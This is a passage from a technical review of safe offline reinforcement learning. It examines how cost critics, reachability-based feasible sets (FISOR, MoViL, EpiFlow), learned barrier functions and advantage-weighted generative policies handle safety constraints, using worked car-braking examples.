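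A common precaution is to train several cost critics and use a high estimate. Keswani and colleagues take the higher of two estimates. *Don't Trade Off Safety* uses an upper confidence bound over a larger group of critics, which also rules out some safe policies. In the ten-action example, taking the higher of two independent estimates for each action raises the average minimum from 1.9 to about 3.7, still below the true value of 5. Critics trained on the same log are also not independent, so if no driver ever tried reverse, they may all be wrong about it in the same direction. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest estimate from several critics and calls this a heuristic.

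### Making unfamiliar actions expensive

Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ) raises the predicted cost of actions that the log doesn't support. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, first train a variational autoencoder on the recorded actions. Its encoder turns an action into a distribution over hidden variables, which for familiar actions should be close to a standard normal distribution. If the distance exceeds a threshold, CPQ treats the action as out-of-distribution. The cost critic then minimises

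$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[(Q_c-\mathcal T^{\pi}Q_c)^2\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big],$$

where $\mathcal T^{\pi}Q_c$ is the Bellman target and $\nu$ generates the unfamiliar actions. The first term fits the recorded steps, and the second pushes up the cost of unfamiliar actions. The weight $\alpha$ stops growing once their average predicted cost exceeds 1.5 times the limit. With a limit of 10, reverse gets a cost of about 15, whatever it would really do.

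CPQ uses these inflated costs only to check whether an action's predicted cost is above the limit. If it is, the action's future reward counts as zero. This works as a penalty only because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. In a task with negative rewards, a forbidden action could look better than a permitted one. In preliminary experiments, they subtracted the inflated costs from the reward instead, but this did not work well.

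Their first theorem gives the learned cost exactly:

$$\hat Q_c^{\pi}=Q_c^{\pi}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,(I-\gamma P^{\pi})^{-1}\,\frac{\nu}{\pi_\beta}.$$

Here $P^\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next, and the ratio is large for actions that are likely under $\nu$ but rare in the log. A large enough $\alpha$ raises the estimated cost of all such actions above the limit. The published proof wrongly treats $I-\gamma P^\pi$ as having no negative entries, but its conclusion still holds because the inverse of this matrix equals $I+\gamma P^\pi+\gamma^2(P^\pi)^2+\dots$, so the added cost is at least $\alpha/2$ times the ratio. If the ratio is at least $1/\epsilon$, then $\alpha=2\epsilon\kappa$ is enough for a limit of $\kappa$.

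The theorem requires every action that $\nu$ proposes to have nonzero probability in the log, since otherwise the ratio divides by zero. It therefore covers rare actions but not actions missing from the log, such as reverse. The predicted cost of missing actions depends on how the network generalises.

The second theorem states that the policy's predicted cost is within the limit at every recorded state. Under the first theorem, predictions are never below true costs, so together the two would keep the true cost within the limit. But the first theorem assumes exact Bellman targets, with no error from limited data or from the network, and the second needs at least one action to pass the test in every state. In the log where everyone who met an obstacle drove into it, with a limit of 5, continuing has a cost of 10, and braking, which nobody tried, has an estimated cost of about 7.5. Both actions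 fail the test, so both count as zero and braking gets no advantage. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) argues that in such states it is better to try an unknown action, which might be safe, than one that is certainly dangerous.

CPQ can also be too cautious. The inverse matrix adds up penalties over all future steps, so even a familiar action gets a high cost estimate if the policy is likely to take an unfamiliar one later. Xu and colleagues found that CPQ's costs were sometimes below the limit, which they attribute to detector errors that let familiar actions into $\nu$ and inflate their costs. On the DSRL driving tasks, Liu and colleagues found that CPQ's normalised cost averaged 0.05, but its normalised reward was −0.06, below the bottom of the reference range.

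On other tasks CPQ was unsafe, with normalised costs of 9.66 on CarButton1 and 12.51 on CarButton2. Haroon and Fleming found it within the limit on only 4 of 15 tasks. A later, related method, *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), raises the predicted cost of known unsafe actions as well as unfamiliar ones.

Lagrangian methods replace the pass-or-fail test with an adjustable weight on cost, $\lambda$, as the primal-dual algorithms do. BCQ-Lag, for example, generates actions with a model of the logged data, adjusts them slightly, and looks for a high value of $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$. Offline, the program has to set $\lambda$ from estimated costs, so a critic that underestimates cost also makes $\lambda$ too low. Liu and colleagues report average normalised costs of 2.88 for BCQ-Lag in Safety Gymnasium and 3.7 in Bullet Safety Gym. They attribute the erratic results of CPQ and the Lagrangian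 methods to misestimated cost values, but they infer this from how the policies behaved.

### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning avoids the problem of unfamiliar next actions by never asking the critic about them. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, designed it for rewards. It trains a second network, $V(s)$, on the values of the actions recorded in each state, and uses $V(s')$ in the Bellman target in place of $Q(s',a')$. An ordinary squared error would make $V$ the average over recorded actions. To get close to the best one instead, they use an asymmetric loss,

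$$L_\tau(u)=\big|\tau-\mathbb 1(u<0)\big|\,u^2,\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

With $\tau=0.9$, an error counts nine times as much when $V$ is too low as when it is too high, which pulls $V$ towards the higher values. The resulting $V$ is called an expectile, and it approaches the highest value among the recorded actions as $\tau$ approaches 1.

For costs, the best action is the one with the lowest value, so Koirala et al. and Keswani et al. reverse the loss by setting $u=V(s)-Q(s,a)$. Keswani et al. apply it to their worst-violation critic, known as a reachability critic. *FAWAC* (Koirala, Jiang et al., 2024) uses the same reversed loss for summed cost.

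Implicit Q-learning uses two networks to separate the effect of an action from the effect of chance. Suppose the obstacle is a deer, and one driver who continued avoided a crash only because the deer ran off. A low expectile taken directly over outcomes would treat that run as evidence that continuing is safe. Implicit Q-learning first averages over outcomes in $Q$, using an ordinary squared error, and then takes the expectile over actions.

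### What the expectile does to the braking example

Let a fraction $p$ of the records at 30 metres brake, with a future cost of 0, and let the rest continue, with a future cost of 10. With an asymmetry of 0.9, the learned state value $V$ minimises

$$0.9\,p\,V^2+0.1\,(1-p)\,(10-V)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.9\,pV=0.1\,(1-p)(10-V)$, and therefore

$$V=\frac{1-p}{0.1+0.8\,p}.$$

A policy that brakes with probability $q$ has a true cost of $10(1-q)$, so $V$ is correct only for a policy with $q=1-V/10$.

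| Records that brake | Average cost in the log | Learned value $V$ | Best attainable cost | Braking rate for which $V$ is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 90% |
| 10% | 9.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 9.2 | 0 | 8% |

The learned value can therefore be too low or too high. With a cost limit of 2, if the driver brakes in half the records, the state's value of 1.0 is under the limit, but a policy that copies the log has a true cost of 5. The low value is accurate only if the policy favours the best logged action. If the driver brakes in only 1% of the records, the value greatly overstates the danger, since a driver who always brakes there would never crash. A method that relied on this value would never approach obstacles.

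Raising the asymmetry reduces the second error. When braking makes up 1% of the recorded actions, an asymmetry of about 0.999 brings $V$ down to 1.0. But as the asymmetry approaches 1, $V$ approaches the lowest estimate among the recorded actions, even if that estimate is too low by mistake. The method then selects underestimates again, though only among actions in the log.

Koirala and colleagues describe the reversed loss as a way to discourage underestimating cost. The loss does avoid relying on arbitrary values for unfamiliar actions, but it produces an estimate below the average cost of the logged behaviour. The estimate is therefore accurate only if the policy's cost is lower than that average by the same amount.

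Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, build this requirement into the policy. If the lowest achievable cost from a state is within the budget, then some policy can stay within it, but that doesn't make every policy safe. Their agent carries a budget $\delta$ and may take only actions whose optimal future cost $Q_c^*(s,a)$ is at most $\delta$. After each step, the budget becomes

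$$\delta'=V_c^*(s')+\frac{\delta-Q_c^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

With a budget of 2, the car may brake (cost 0) but not continue (cost 10). The paper proves that any policy that follows this rule keeps its expected cost within the limit, provided that some policy can do so and that $V_c^*$ and $Q_c^*$ are exact. In practice, it estimates both with a low expectile, so the errors in the table remain. It trains the policy on combinations of action and budget that satisfy the rule, without an extra penalty to enforce it, and relies on the policy to stay close to those combinations.

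On DSRL, their method had average normalised costs of 0.57, 0.67 and 0.81 in the three simulators. The method of Koirala and colleagues, which also uses a low-expectile cost critic but has no running budget, had 1.10, 1.01 and 1.24 in the same tests. The budget may explain the difference, but the two methods also generate actions differently.

### What an average hides

Even an exact cost critic predicts only the average future cost, so, like a limit on average cost, it can't distinguish a small, certain cost from a rare, large one with the same average. It gives a value of 1 both to an action that always costs 1 and to one that costs 100 in 1% of cases and nothing otherwise.

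Some methods predict quantiles of the future cost instead. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) uses quantile critics to stabilise cost learning in an agent that still collects new data. Quantiles can show rare disasters only if they reach far enough into the tail. A critic with 20 evenly spaced quantiles, from 2.5% to 97.5%, would predict zero at every quantile for the action that costs 100 in 1% of cases.

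The log may not contain a rare disaster. If an action has a 1% chance of incurring a cost of 100 and the log records it 100 times, there is a 37% chance that none of those records includes the cost. Any critic that fits such a log will estimate the action's cost as zero.

### Measured errors

The clearest recent measurement comes from online training, where Gao and colleagues paused two standard algorithms at various points and compared the critic's predictions with the average discounted cost of 1,000 fresh episodes. The predictions were consistently and significantly too low across several environments. Offline learners can't collect new data to correct such errors, but many add pessimism that these two algorithms lack, so the size of the bias may be different offline.

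*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* tested its models and critics on unfamiliar trajectories. The prediction error was largest for the simulated half-cheetah, where the agent also behaved more conservatively.

Haroon and Fleming trained a safety value on comparisons of short clips, without Bellman targets, and measured how far separately trained networks agreed. The value ranked whole trajectories reliably, but when they compared the top 1% of individual steps across training runs, the overlap ranged from 39% to 92%. Networks trained with a label on every step disagreed about as much. A value can therefore be good enough to separate safer trajectories from less safe ones and still be unreliable for choosing between two actions. Even when they used the true costs to reweight recorded actions, the resulting half-cheetah policy had a cost of 235 against a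 limit of 20, so some of the danger comes from how a method turns values into a policy.

Researchers with only the log can test a critic for the behaviour policy by training it on some runs and comparing its predictions with the total costs recorded in the others. The log doesn't contain these totals for a new policy, except in runs where the recorded actions happen to match the ones that policy would choose.

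## Can a policy be kept safe at every step using logged data alone?

Average future cost is a poor basis for a rule that permits no violations, so several offline methods instead estimate from which states it is still possible to stay safe. Some of these estimates come with proofs, but the proofs rely on assumptions that can't be confirmed from logged data, such as that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The proofs also apply only to idealised sets and value functions, not to the trained policy that picks the actions.

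### The worst future violation

These methods draw on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a part of control theory that works out from which states a controller can avoid danger forever. It starts with a function $h(s)$ that is above zero when state $s$ breaks a rule and zero or below otherwise. The value of a state is the highest $h$ in the rest of the run, under the policy that keeps this maximum as low as possible:

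$$V_h^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\ \max_{t\ge 0}\ h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s .$$

$Q_h^*(s,a)$ is $V_h^*(s)$ with the first action fixed to $a$. The feasible set consists of all states with $V_h^*(s)\le 0$, from which some policy can avoid every future violation.

For the car approaching an obstacle, let $h$ be minus the remaining distance in metres. Full braking from 30 metres stops the car 5 metres short, so the value there is −5. After one more second without braking, $h$ is −10 and the constraint still holds, but even full braking would now take the car 15 metres too far, so the value is +15. At 30 metres, $Q_h^*$ is therefore −5 for "brake" and +15 for "continue", so its sign identifies the fatal decision before the car violates the constraint.

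One could instead require the summed future cost to be zero, but Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* that this works badly with a neural network. Costs are never negative, so a feasible state has a summed cost of exactly zero, and any overestimate makes it look infeasible. The worst-violation value can be negative as well as positive, which leaves a margin for error. When they replaced it with a summed-cost critic, the estimated infeasible region became far too large, and the normalised reward on CarRun fell from 0.73 to −0.33.

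### Why discounting moves the boundary

A log consists of single steps, so the learner needs a rule that links the value of one state to the value of the next. Without discounting, the rule is that the worst violation from now on is the larger of the present $h$ and the worst violation from the next state on. This rule has false solutions. If $h$ never exceeds 25, a network that outputs 25 for every state satisfies the rule but classifies every state as infeasible. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal et al., 2025) describes the same problem with the signs reversed.

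The standard remedy is the discounted feasible Bellman operator:

$$(\mathcal P^*Q_h)(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\Big\}.$$

Applying it repeatedly converges to the same solution from any starting point. That solution approaches $Q_h^*$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For any $\gamma$ below 1, it is the solution to a slightly different problem, and its zero level may not match the true boundary.

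The present $h(s)$ is never larger than the maximum in the formula, so mixing it in can only lower the value. Exact discounting can therefore make an infeasible state look feasible, but it cannot make a feasible state look infeasible.

The size of the shift depends on the settings. DSRL records costs but no function $h$, so Zheng and colleagues set $h$ to −1 when the cost is zero and to 25 when it is positive, with $\gamma=0.99$. A state $n$ steps before an unavoidable violation then has a value of

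$$26\times 0.99^{\,n}-1,$$

which is positive up to $n=324$ and negative from 325 on. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, 324 steps is about half a minute, much longer than it takes to brake. An aircraft can pass its point of no return over an ocean an hour before it runs out of fuel, and with these settings it would look safe for most of that hour.

### FISOR

Zheng and colleagues' method, FISOR, was the first widely used offline version of this idea. It learns the worst-violation critic from the log, replacing the minimum over all actions with a low expectile over recorded actions, and separately learns a reward critic. It then trains a diffusion model to imitate the recorded actions, weighting them by what the critics predict. In states it estimates to be feasible, it gives zero weight to actions with $Q_h>0$ and weights the rest more heavily the higher their estimated reward.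 In states it estimates to be infeasible, it ignores reward and gives the most weight to the actions with the mildest predicted violations. When the policy runs, it samples 16 actions and takes the one with the lowest $Q_h$. Keswani and colleagues' 2026 method uses the same critic, with the same values of −1 and 25.

A lemma supports FISOR's treatment of feasible states by showing that if a policy takes only actions with $Q_h^*(s,a)\le 0$, each action leads to another feasible state, so a run that starts in a feasible state never violates a safety constraint. But the lemma requires the exact $Q_h^*$, while FISOR uses a fitted estimate, and the choice of expectile alone can change the result considerably.

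To see how, suppose a share $p$ of the recorded actions in some state are safe forever, with a value of −1, and the rest lead to an immediate violation, with a value of about 25. FISOR's expectile setting of 0.9 gives

$$V_h=\frac{2.5-3.4\,p}{0.1+0.8\,p},$$

which is zero or below only if $p$ is at least 74%. If half the recorded drivers braked at 30 metres, FISOR would classify that state as infeasible even though braking works. The error is on the cautious side, and the policy would still favour braking, but it would ignore reward in a state where it could have pursued both.

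The 74% figure depends on assigning a violation the value 25. If that value were 1, a 10% share of safe actions would be enough, but the critic would detect unavoidable violations only up to 68 steps ahead. Zheng and colleagues chose 25 because FISOR worked best when the average predicted value was near zero. Someone with only the log can check that average, but it doesn't show where the true boundary lies.

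When an action's outcome is random, the critic can count an unsafe action as safe. It averages over outcomes, so an action that violates a rule with probability $q$ and is otherwise safe has a value of about $-1+26q$, which is below zero for any $q$ under about 4%. An action with a 1% chance of a crash therefore counts as safe, but a policy that takes such an action 100 times crashes in 63% of runs. FISOR's zero-violation target is meaningful only if each action's outcome is certain or nearly so.

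Zheng and colleagues write that FISOR guarantees safety on all their benchmark tasks, but they count a task as safe if the average cost is within a limit of 5 or 10. On CarGoal1, FISOR's average cost was about 8 per run, or 0.83 of the limit of 10. This meets the cost limit but not a rule that allows no violations.

### Removing infeasible states layer by layer

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents MoViL, a method that does not use discounting. MoViL checks whether the agent can stay safe from a given state for one more step, then for two, then for three, and so on.

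Let $\mathcal K_0$ be the set of states that break no rule now. Each later set keeps only the states from which some action is certain to lead into the previous set:

$$\mathcal K_{k+1}=\mathcal K_k\cap\{s:\ \text{some action } a \text{ has } P(\mathcal K_k\mid s,a)=1\}.$$

$\mathcal K_k$ therefore contains the states from which some policy can stay safe for $k$ more steps. With one-second steps, a car travelling at 20 metres per second under full braking covers 16 metres in the first second, slowing to 12 metres per second, and 8 metres in the next. If it starts 10 metres from the obstacle, it is in $\mathcal K_0$ but not in $\mathcal K_1$. If it starts 22 metres away, it is in $\mathcal K_1$ but not in $\mathcal K_2$, because it has only 6 metres left after the first second. If it starts 30 metres away, it is in every set.

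The sets can only shrink. Wang and Zhang's first theorem shows that their limit is exactly the feasible set, $\mathcal K_\infty$, if $\mathcal K_0$ is closed, the action set is closed and bounded, and the next state's distribution varies continuously with the state and action. The theorem applies to the ideal sets, which nobody can compute without knowing the transition rule.

MoViL approximates them from the log as follows.

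1. At layer $k$, each recorded step gets the label 1 if it involved no violation and its next state belongs to the learned set from layer $k-1$. Otherwise it gets 0.
2. A network learns to predict the label from the state alone. Training gives extra weight to the label 1, and a calibration on separate runs then removes the effect of that weighting. The result, $\hat p_k(s)$, estimates the share of the logged behaviour in that state that leads safely onward.
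3. The state stays in the set if $\hat p_k(s)$ is at least a threshold $p_{\min}$, which Wang and Zhang set to 0.1.
4. A recorded state stays in regardless of the network if the log shows at least $k$ steps without a violation after it. Wang and Zhang call these records witnesses.
5. The procedure stops when the share of held-out states in the set has almost stopped falling.

Witnesses matter because removals are permanent. If the network wrongly removes a feasible state, the steps that lead to it get the label 0 at the next layer, and the error can spread backwards through the set. An infeasible state wrongly kept in the set may still drop out later. A state is protected only for as many layers as there are recorded safe steps following it, so one followed by 15 safe steps loses its protection at layer 16.

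The labels are always 0 or 1 however far ahead the danger lies, which is their main advantage over a discounted value. But a procedure that stops after 20 layers has only checked the next 20 steps. It relies on the assumption that once the results stop changing, they would stay the same over longer horizons.

### The recovery theorem

Wang and Zhang's second theorem states when the learned sets are correct. Let $\mathcal C$ be a set of states that break no rule now. The theorem keeps the conditions of the first one and adds three more:

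- Transitions are deterministic, so each action in each state has only one possible result.
- In every state of $\mathcal C$, the logged behaviour has a probability of at least $\alpha$ of taking an action that causes no violation and leads to another state in $\mathcal C$.
- At every layer, and for every state still in the set, the estimate $\hat p_k(s)$ is at most $\varepsilon_-$ below and at most $\varepsilon_+$ above the true probability of the label 1 (after any correction from witnesses).

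If the threshold satisfies

$$\varepsilon_+<p_{\min}\le\alpha-\varepsilon_-,$$

then at every layer

$$\mathcal C\subseteq\hat{\mathcal K}_k\subseteq\mathcal K_k ,$$

where $\hat{\mathcal K}_k$ is the learned set. In the limit, the learned set contains all of $\mathcal C$ and no infeasible state. If the entire feasible set qualifies as $\mathcal C$, the method recovers it exactly.

If the estimates can be wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction, the threshold must be above 0.05 and no higher than $\alpha-0.05$, so $\alpha$ must be more than 0.10. With Wang and Zhang's threshold of 0.1, $\alpha$ must be at least 0.15, which means at least 15% of the logged behaviour in every state of $\mathcal C$ must lead safely onward.

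The proof uses $\alpha$ only to show that feasible states stay in the set. It relies on deterministic transitions and $\varepsilon_+<p_{\min}$ to show that infeasible states are removed. An infeasible state eventually has no action that leads into the previous set, so the true share of such actions is zero, and an overestimate smaller than the threshold can't keep the state in the set. Poor coverage therefore makes the learned set too small but not unsafe. For example, if every driver in the log who met an obstacle hit it, MoViL would remove the state 30 metres away, even though braking there would have prevented the collision.

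A log can't prove determinism, but it can disprove it by recording the same state and action with two different results. With continuous states, an exact repeat almost never occurs. Determinism is also essential. Suppose every action in some state has a 90% chance of causing a violation. One step in ten then gets the label 1, which is exactly the threshold, so even a perfect estimate would keep this state in the set. Witnesses make the problem worse because they keep a state in the set when one driver escaped from it by luck.

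A researcher can get partial evidence about $\alpha$ from the log by grouping similar states and counting how often the recorded action led to a safe next state. But the theorem requires a minimum for every state, and most states occur in the log once or never. Whether a state belongs to $\mathcal C$ also depends on what happens after the recorded run ends.

The error bounds have the same weakness. Held-out runs can show that the estimates are accurate on average over states like those in the log, but the theorem requires a bound that holds everywhere, at every layer. An average error of 0.01 could include an error of 0.5 in 2% of states. For states that aren't in the log, there are no labels to check the estimates against.

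### A test against a numerical reference

Wang and Zhang tested the learned set on a Dubins car, a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can avoid a round obstacle only by steering. The problem has just three state variables (two for position and one for heading), so it is small enough to solve numerically. They trained on 200,000 recorded steps, including many that started near the obstacle, and used the equations of motion to compute a reference feasible set on a fine grid. They then classified 60,000 test states, half drawn from a ring around the obstacle. The comparison included FVI, a method that learns with the car's true equations.

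| Method | Infeasible states classified as safe | Feasible states classified as unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |
| FVI (knows the equations) | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 seconds |

MoViL's set is closest to the reference overall, but FISOR made fewer of the errors that cause crashes. A car that starts in one of the states in MoViL's 0.42% will hit the obstacle whatever it does. These errors are also likely to lie along the boundary of the feasible set, where a policy seeking reward tends to go because the shortest route passes close to the obstacle. MoViL's set is more useful than FISOR's, since a policy restricted to FISOR's set would have to avoid one in eighteen feasible states.

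Wang and Zhang link FISOR's caution to its discounted values, whose zero level does not mark the true boundary. But exact discounting shifts the boundary toward less caution, so these errors must come from the fitting. The expectile is the most likely cause, because only sharp steering in the right direction avoids a crash close to the obstacle, and most recorded actions there fail.

The test conditions are close to ideal because the car's motion is deterministic, there are only three variables, and the data is dense where it matters. Nobody has the reference set for a real log, because computing it requires the equations of motion, which the method is designed to work without.

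### From a safe set to an action

To choose actions, MoViL trains two more networks, each of which predicts whether taking a given action in a given state will avoid violations and end in the learned feasible set. A separate policy, cloned from high-reward, low-cost runs, proposes an action, and the agent takes it if the lower of the two predictions is at least 0.99.

If the proposal fails, a fallback generates nine random variations of it, and the agent takes whichever of the ten actions has the lowest predicted cost. The fallback never applies the 0.99 test to this choice, so the agent takes one of the actions even if all ten would fail. For example, if the proposal is to brake gently when only full braking would help, the variations brake slightly harder or softer, and the best of them may still end in a crash. The critic that ranks the actions also predicts the cost of taking each one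 and then behaving like the drivers in the log, who may have been reckless.

The recovery theorem covers only the learned sets of states. No proof covers the action networks or the fallback, and in a stochastic environment an action with a 1% risk of violation can pass the 0.99 test. In practice the combination kept costs low but not zero, averaging about 0.03 to 0.04 of a limit of 10 on the DSRL tasks that Wang and Zhang ran. They also compared thresholds by running the policies in the simulator, which someone with only logged data could not do. On DroneCircle, raising $p_{\min}$ from 0.005 to 0.2 reduced cost, but raising it to 0.3 increased it again.

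### Safety and reward in one value

FISOR and MoViL learn safety and reward separately and then switch between them. Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *EpiFlow*, learn a single value for both, so that the policy can aim for the highest reward that is compatible with permanent safety. They add a reward target $z$ to the state and define

$$\hat V(s,z)=\max_{\pi}\ \min\Big\{\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}r(s_t)-z,\ \ \min_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\ell(s_t)\Big\}.$$

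Here $\ell$ has the opposite sign to $h$, so it is negative when a state breaks a rule. The first term is at least zero if the policy earns at least $z$, and the second is at least zero if the policy never breaks a rule, so their minimum is at least zero only if both hold. The largest $z$ for which $\hat V(s,z)\ge 0$ is therefore the most that a safe policy can earn from $s$. EpiFlow finds this $z$ by repeatedly halving an interval, and trains a flow model to pick actions with a high value at that $z$.

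The value obeys a one-step rule much like the one for safety alone:

$$\hat V(s,z)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \gamma\max_{a}\hat V(s',z')\Big\},\qquad z'=\frac{z-r(s)}{\gamma}.$$

The target $z$ appears only as an input that changes from one step to the next. A network that ignores $z$ and outputs the pure safety value satisfies the rule just as well. Tayal and colleagues found that their network came close to doing this, as its output hardly changed with $z$. If a network ignored $z$ completely, every target would look achievable in a safe state, and the policy would pursue safety with no regard for reward.

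To prevent this, they use an upper bound that they prove for the true value:

$$\hat V(s,z)\le\min\{V_r(s)-z,\ V_s(s)\},$$

where $V_r$ is the highest reward any policy can earn and $V_s$ is the best safety value. Training penalises the network when it exceeds the bound, which makes the output depend on $z$ again. The bound is loose, though, because the two terms may come from different policies. Suppose continuing earns 10 and ends in a crash, while braking earns 2 and is safe. With a target of 8, the bound permits a value of zero, since one policy earns more than 8 and another is safe. No single policy does both, and only the one-step rule can teach the network that.

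EpiFlow's discounting keeps the boundary between feasible and infeasible states in place, because multiplying $\ell$ by a positive number never changes its sign, but it removes the margin on the safe side. In a run that never ends, $\gamma^t\ell(s_t)$ shrinks to zero even if every state is perfectly safe, so the exact safety value of every feasible state is zero. An infeasible state $n$ steps before a violation with $\ell=-1$ has a value of $-\gamma^n$, which is about −0.05 for 300 steps and $\gamma=0.99$. A network error of 0.05 is then enough to reverse the classification. FISOR's operator instead keeps a value near −1 for safe states but moves the boundary.

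The theorem behind EpiFlow assumes deterministic transitions and describes the exact value. Tayal and colleagues state that the learned policy is not formally verified. They also explain that random transitions are hard to handle offline because the learner would have to know an action's worst result to guard against it, and each recorded step contains only the result that occurred.

### Barrier functions learned from a log

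Control engineers have another tool for every-step safety, the control barrier function. It is a function $B(x)$ of the state that is zero or above inside a safe region and negative outside it. It must also be possible, at every state, to find an action $u$ within the machine's limits for which

$$\dot B(x,u)+\kappa\big(B(x)\big)\ge 0 .$$

$\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes, and $\kappa$ is an increasing function with $\kappa(0)=0$. The condition allows $B to fall quickly far inside the region, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge. By a standard theorem, any sufficiently smooth controller that always satisfies this condition keeps the system in the region if the system starts there.

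For the car, the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop works as a barrier $B$. When the car is 30 metres from the obstacle and moving at 20 metres per second, $B$ is 5 metres. Without braking, $B$ falls at 20 metres per second. If $\kappa(B)=B$, the condition limits that rate to 5 metres per second, so the car must brake at 6 metres per second squared or more. As $B$ approaches zero, the required braking approaches the car's maximum of 8 metres per second squared. In practice, a safety filter replaces another controller's proposed action with the closest one that satisfies the condition.

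The engineer who wrote this barrier knew how well the car brakes. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) instead learn a barrier from a log in which every state is labeled safe or unsafe. They train a network $B$ to be positive on safe states and negative on unsafe ones, and to satisfy the barrier condition along the recorded steps. To discourage unfamiliar states, they also sample random actions, use a learned model of the motion to predict where each would lead, and lower $B$ at those predicted states. Their method assumes that the motion depends linearly on the action, and they state that it has no formal guarantee.

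Labels are a weak point of this method. In the two robot tasks, a state is labelled unsafe if the robot exceeds its speed limit and safe otherwise, so a safe-but-infeasible state is labelled safe. For the car at 10 metres, training would push $B$ above zero even though no action can satisfy the barrier condition for long.

Tabbara and Sibai's experiments also show that a learned filter can make a policy less safe. On a swimming robot, the average normalised cost of five policies was 1.49 without a filter. A barrier trained without the conservative term raised it to 2.34, and the conservative version reduced it to 0.59. One of the five policies still exceeded the cost limit with the conservative filter, at 1.40.

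V-OCBF does not need such labels because it propagates estimates of danger from later states to earlier ones. Its training target is the discounted feasible operator used in FISOR with the sign reversed, and like FISOR, it replaces the value of the best action with an expectile over the recorded actions. Unlike FISOR, it has no separate critic for actions, so it takes the expectile directly over recorded outcomes and can judge a state safe because one of those outcomes avoided danger by luck.

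Tayal and colleagues claim a guarantee for an ideal case, in which an exact barrier and exact derivatives keep the system in the safe region from one step to the next. The finished controller has neither, and its filter uses a model of the motion learned from the same log to estimate how an action changes the state. The filter also includes a slack variable, which lets it violate the barrier condition, at a penalty, when no available action satisfies the condition. The condition is therefore not a hard constraint, although the slack stayed near zero in their experiments.

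On a steering task like the Dubins car, V-OCBF used a log of random steering and completed 98.28% of runs without a collision, compared with 95.78% for FISOR and 48.92% for plain behavior cloning. When the filter used the true equations of motion instead of a learned model, the figure rose to 99.52%. Errors in the learned model therefore account for most of the collisions, but about one run in 200 still failed with the true equations.

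## Does a generative policy keep the safety that the cost estimates promise?

Cost critics and feasible sets only rate actions, and most recent offline methods use a generative policy to propose them. The policy's samples resemble recorded actions, so the critic seldom has to rate one for which the log has no evidence. But the recorded actions include unsafe ones. If 90% of the drivers who came within 30 metres of the obstacle continued, an accurate model of the log also continues 90% of the time in that situation. Each method therefore needs a way to steer the model away from the unsafe actions in its training data.

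### Weighting the recorded actions

The most common way is advantage-weighted regression. This is behaviour cloning in which each recorded action counts with a weight, here

$$w(s,a)=\exp\big(\lambda\,(V_c(s)-Q_c(s,a))\big).$$

$V_c(s)$ is the predicted future cost of the state, $Q_c(s,a)$ is that of the action, and $\lambda$, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly cost matters. With plenty of data and a flexible enough model, training produces the policy

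$$\pi_s(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,e^{-\lambda Q_c(s,a)} .$$

$V_c$ drops out because it is the same for every action in a state. The formula multiplies each action's frequency in the log, so actions missing from the log keep a probability of zero, and the probability of a logged action can approach zero but never reach it.

In the braking example, suppose the recorded action is to brake in 10% of the records, with a future cost of 0, and to continue in the other 90%, with a future cost of 10.

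| Inverse temperature | Visits on which the policy brakes | Chance of continuing at least once in 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain cloning) | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 0.2 | 45% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 99.96% | 4% |
| 2 | 99.999998% | 0.0002% |
| 2, weights capped at 200 | 99.93% | 7% |

A policy that brakes on 99.96% of visits still has a 4% chance of driving into an obstacle over 100 such visits.

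The last row uses the settings of LSPC, the method of Koirala and colleagues, which caps the weights at 200. Capping is a common precaution that stops a few rare actions from dominating training. With LSPC's expectile setting, $V_c$ is about 7.9 here, and the uncapped weight for braking would be about 8 million. Cutting that weight to 200 makes the policy less safe than an uncapped one with half the inverse temperature.

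The right $\lambda$ also depends on the units of cost. If a crash had a logged cost of 1 instead of 10, a $\lambda$ of 2 would give a braking rate of only 45%. Koirala and colleagues use 2 for every task.

All of these figures assume an exact critic. If the critic predicts the same cost for both actions, the weights are equal and the policy copies the logged behavior, crashing on 90% of visits whatever $\lambda$ is. If the critic wrongly rates braking as 2 units worse than continuing, then at $\lambda = 1$ the policy brakes on only 1.5% of visits, which is more dangerous than the logged behavior.

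### Searching for reward among safe actions

LSPC applies these weights to a conditional variational autoencoder. An encoder network turns each recorded state and action into a code $z$ of 32 numbers, and a decoder turns the state and the code back into an action. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[w(s,a)\Big(-\log p(a\mid s,z)+\tfrac12\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid s,a)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

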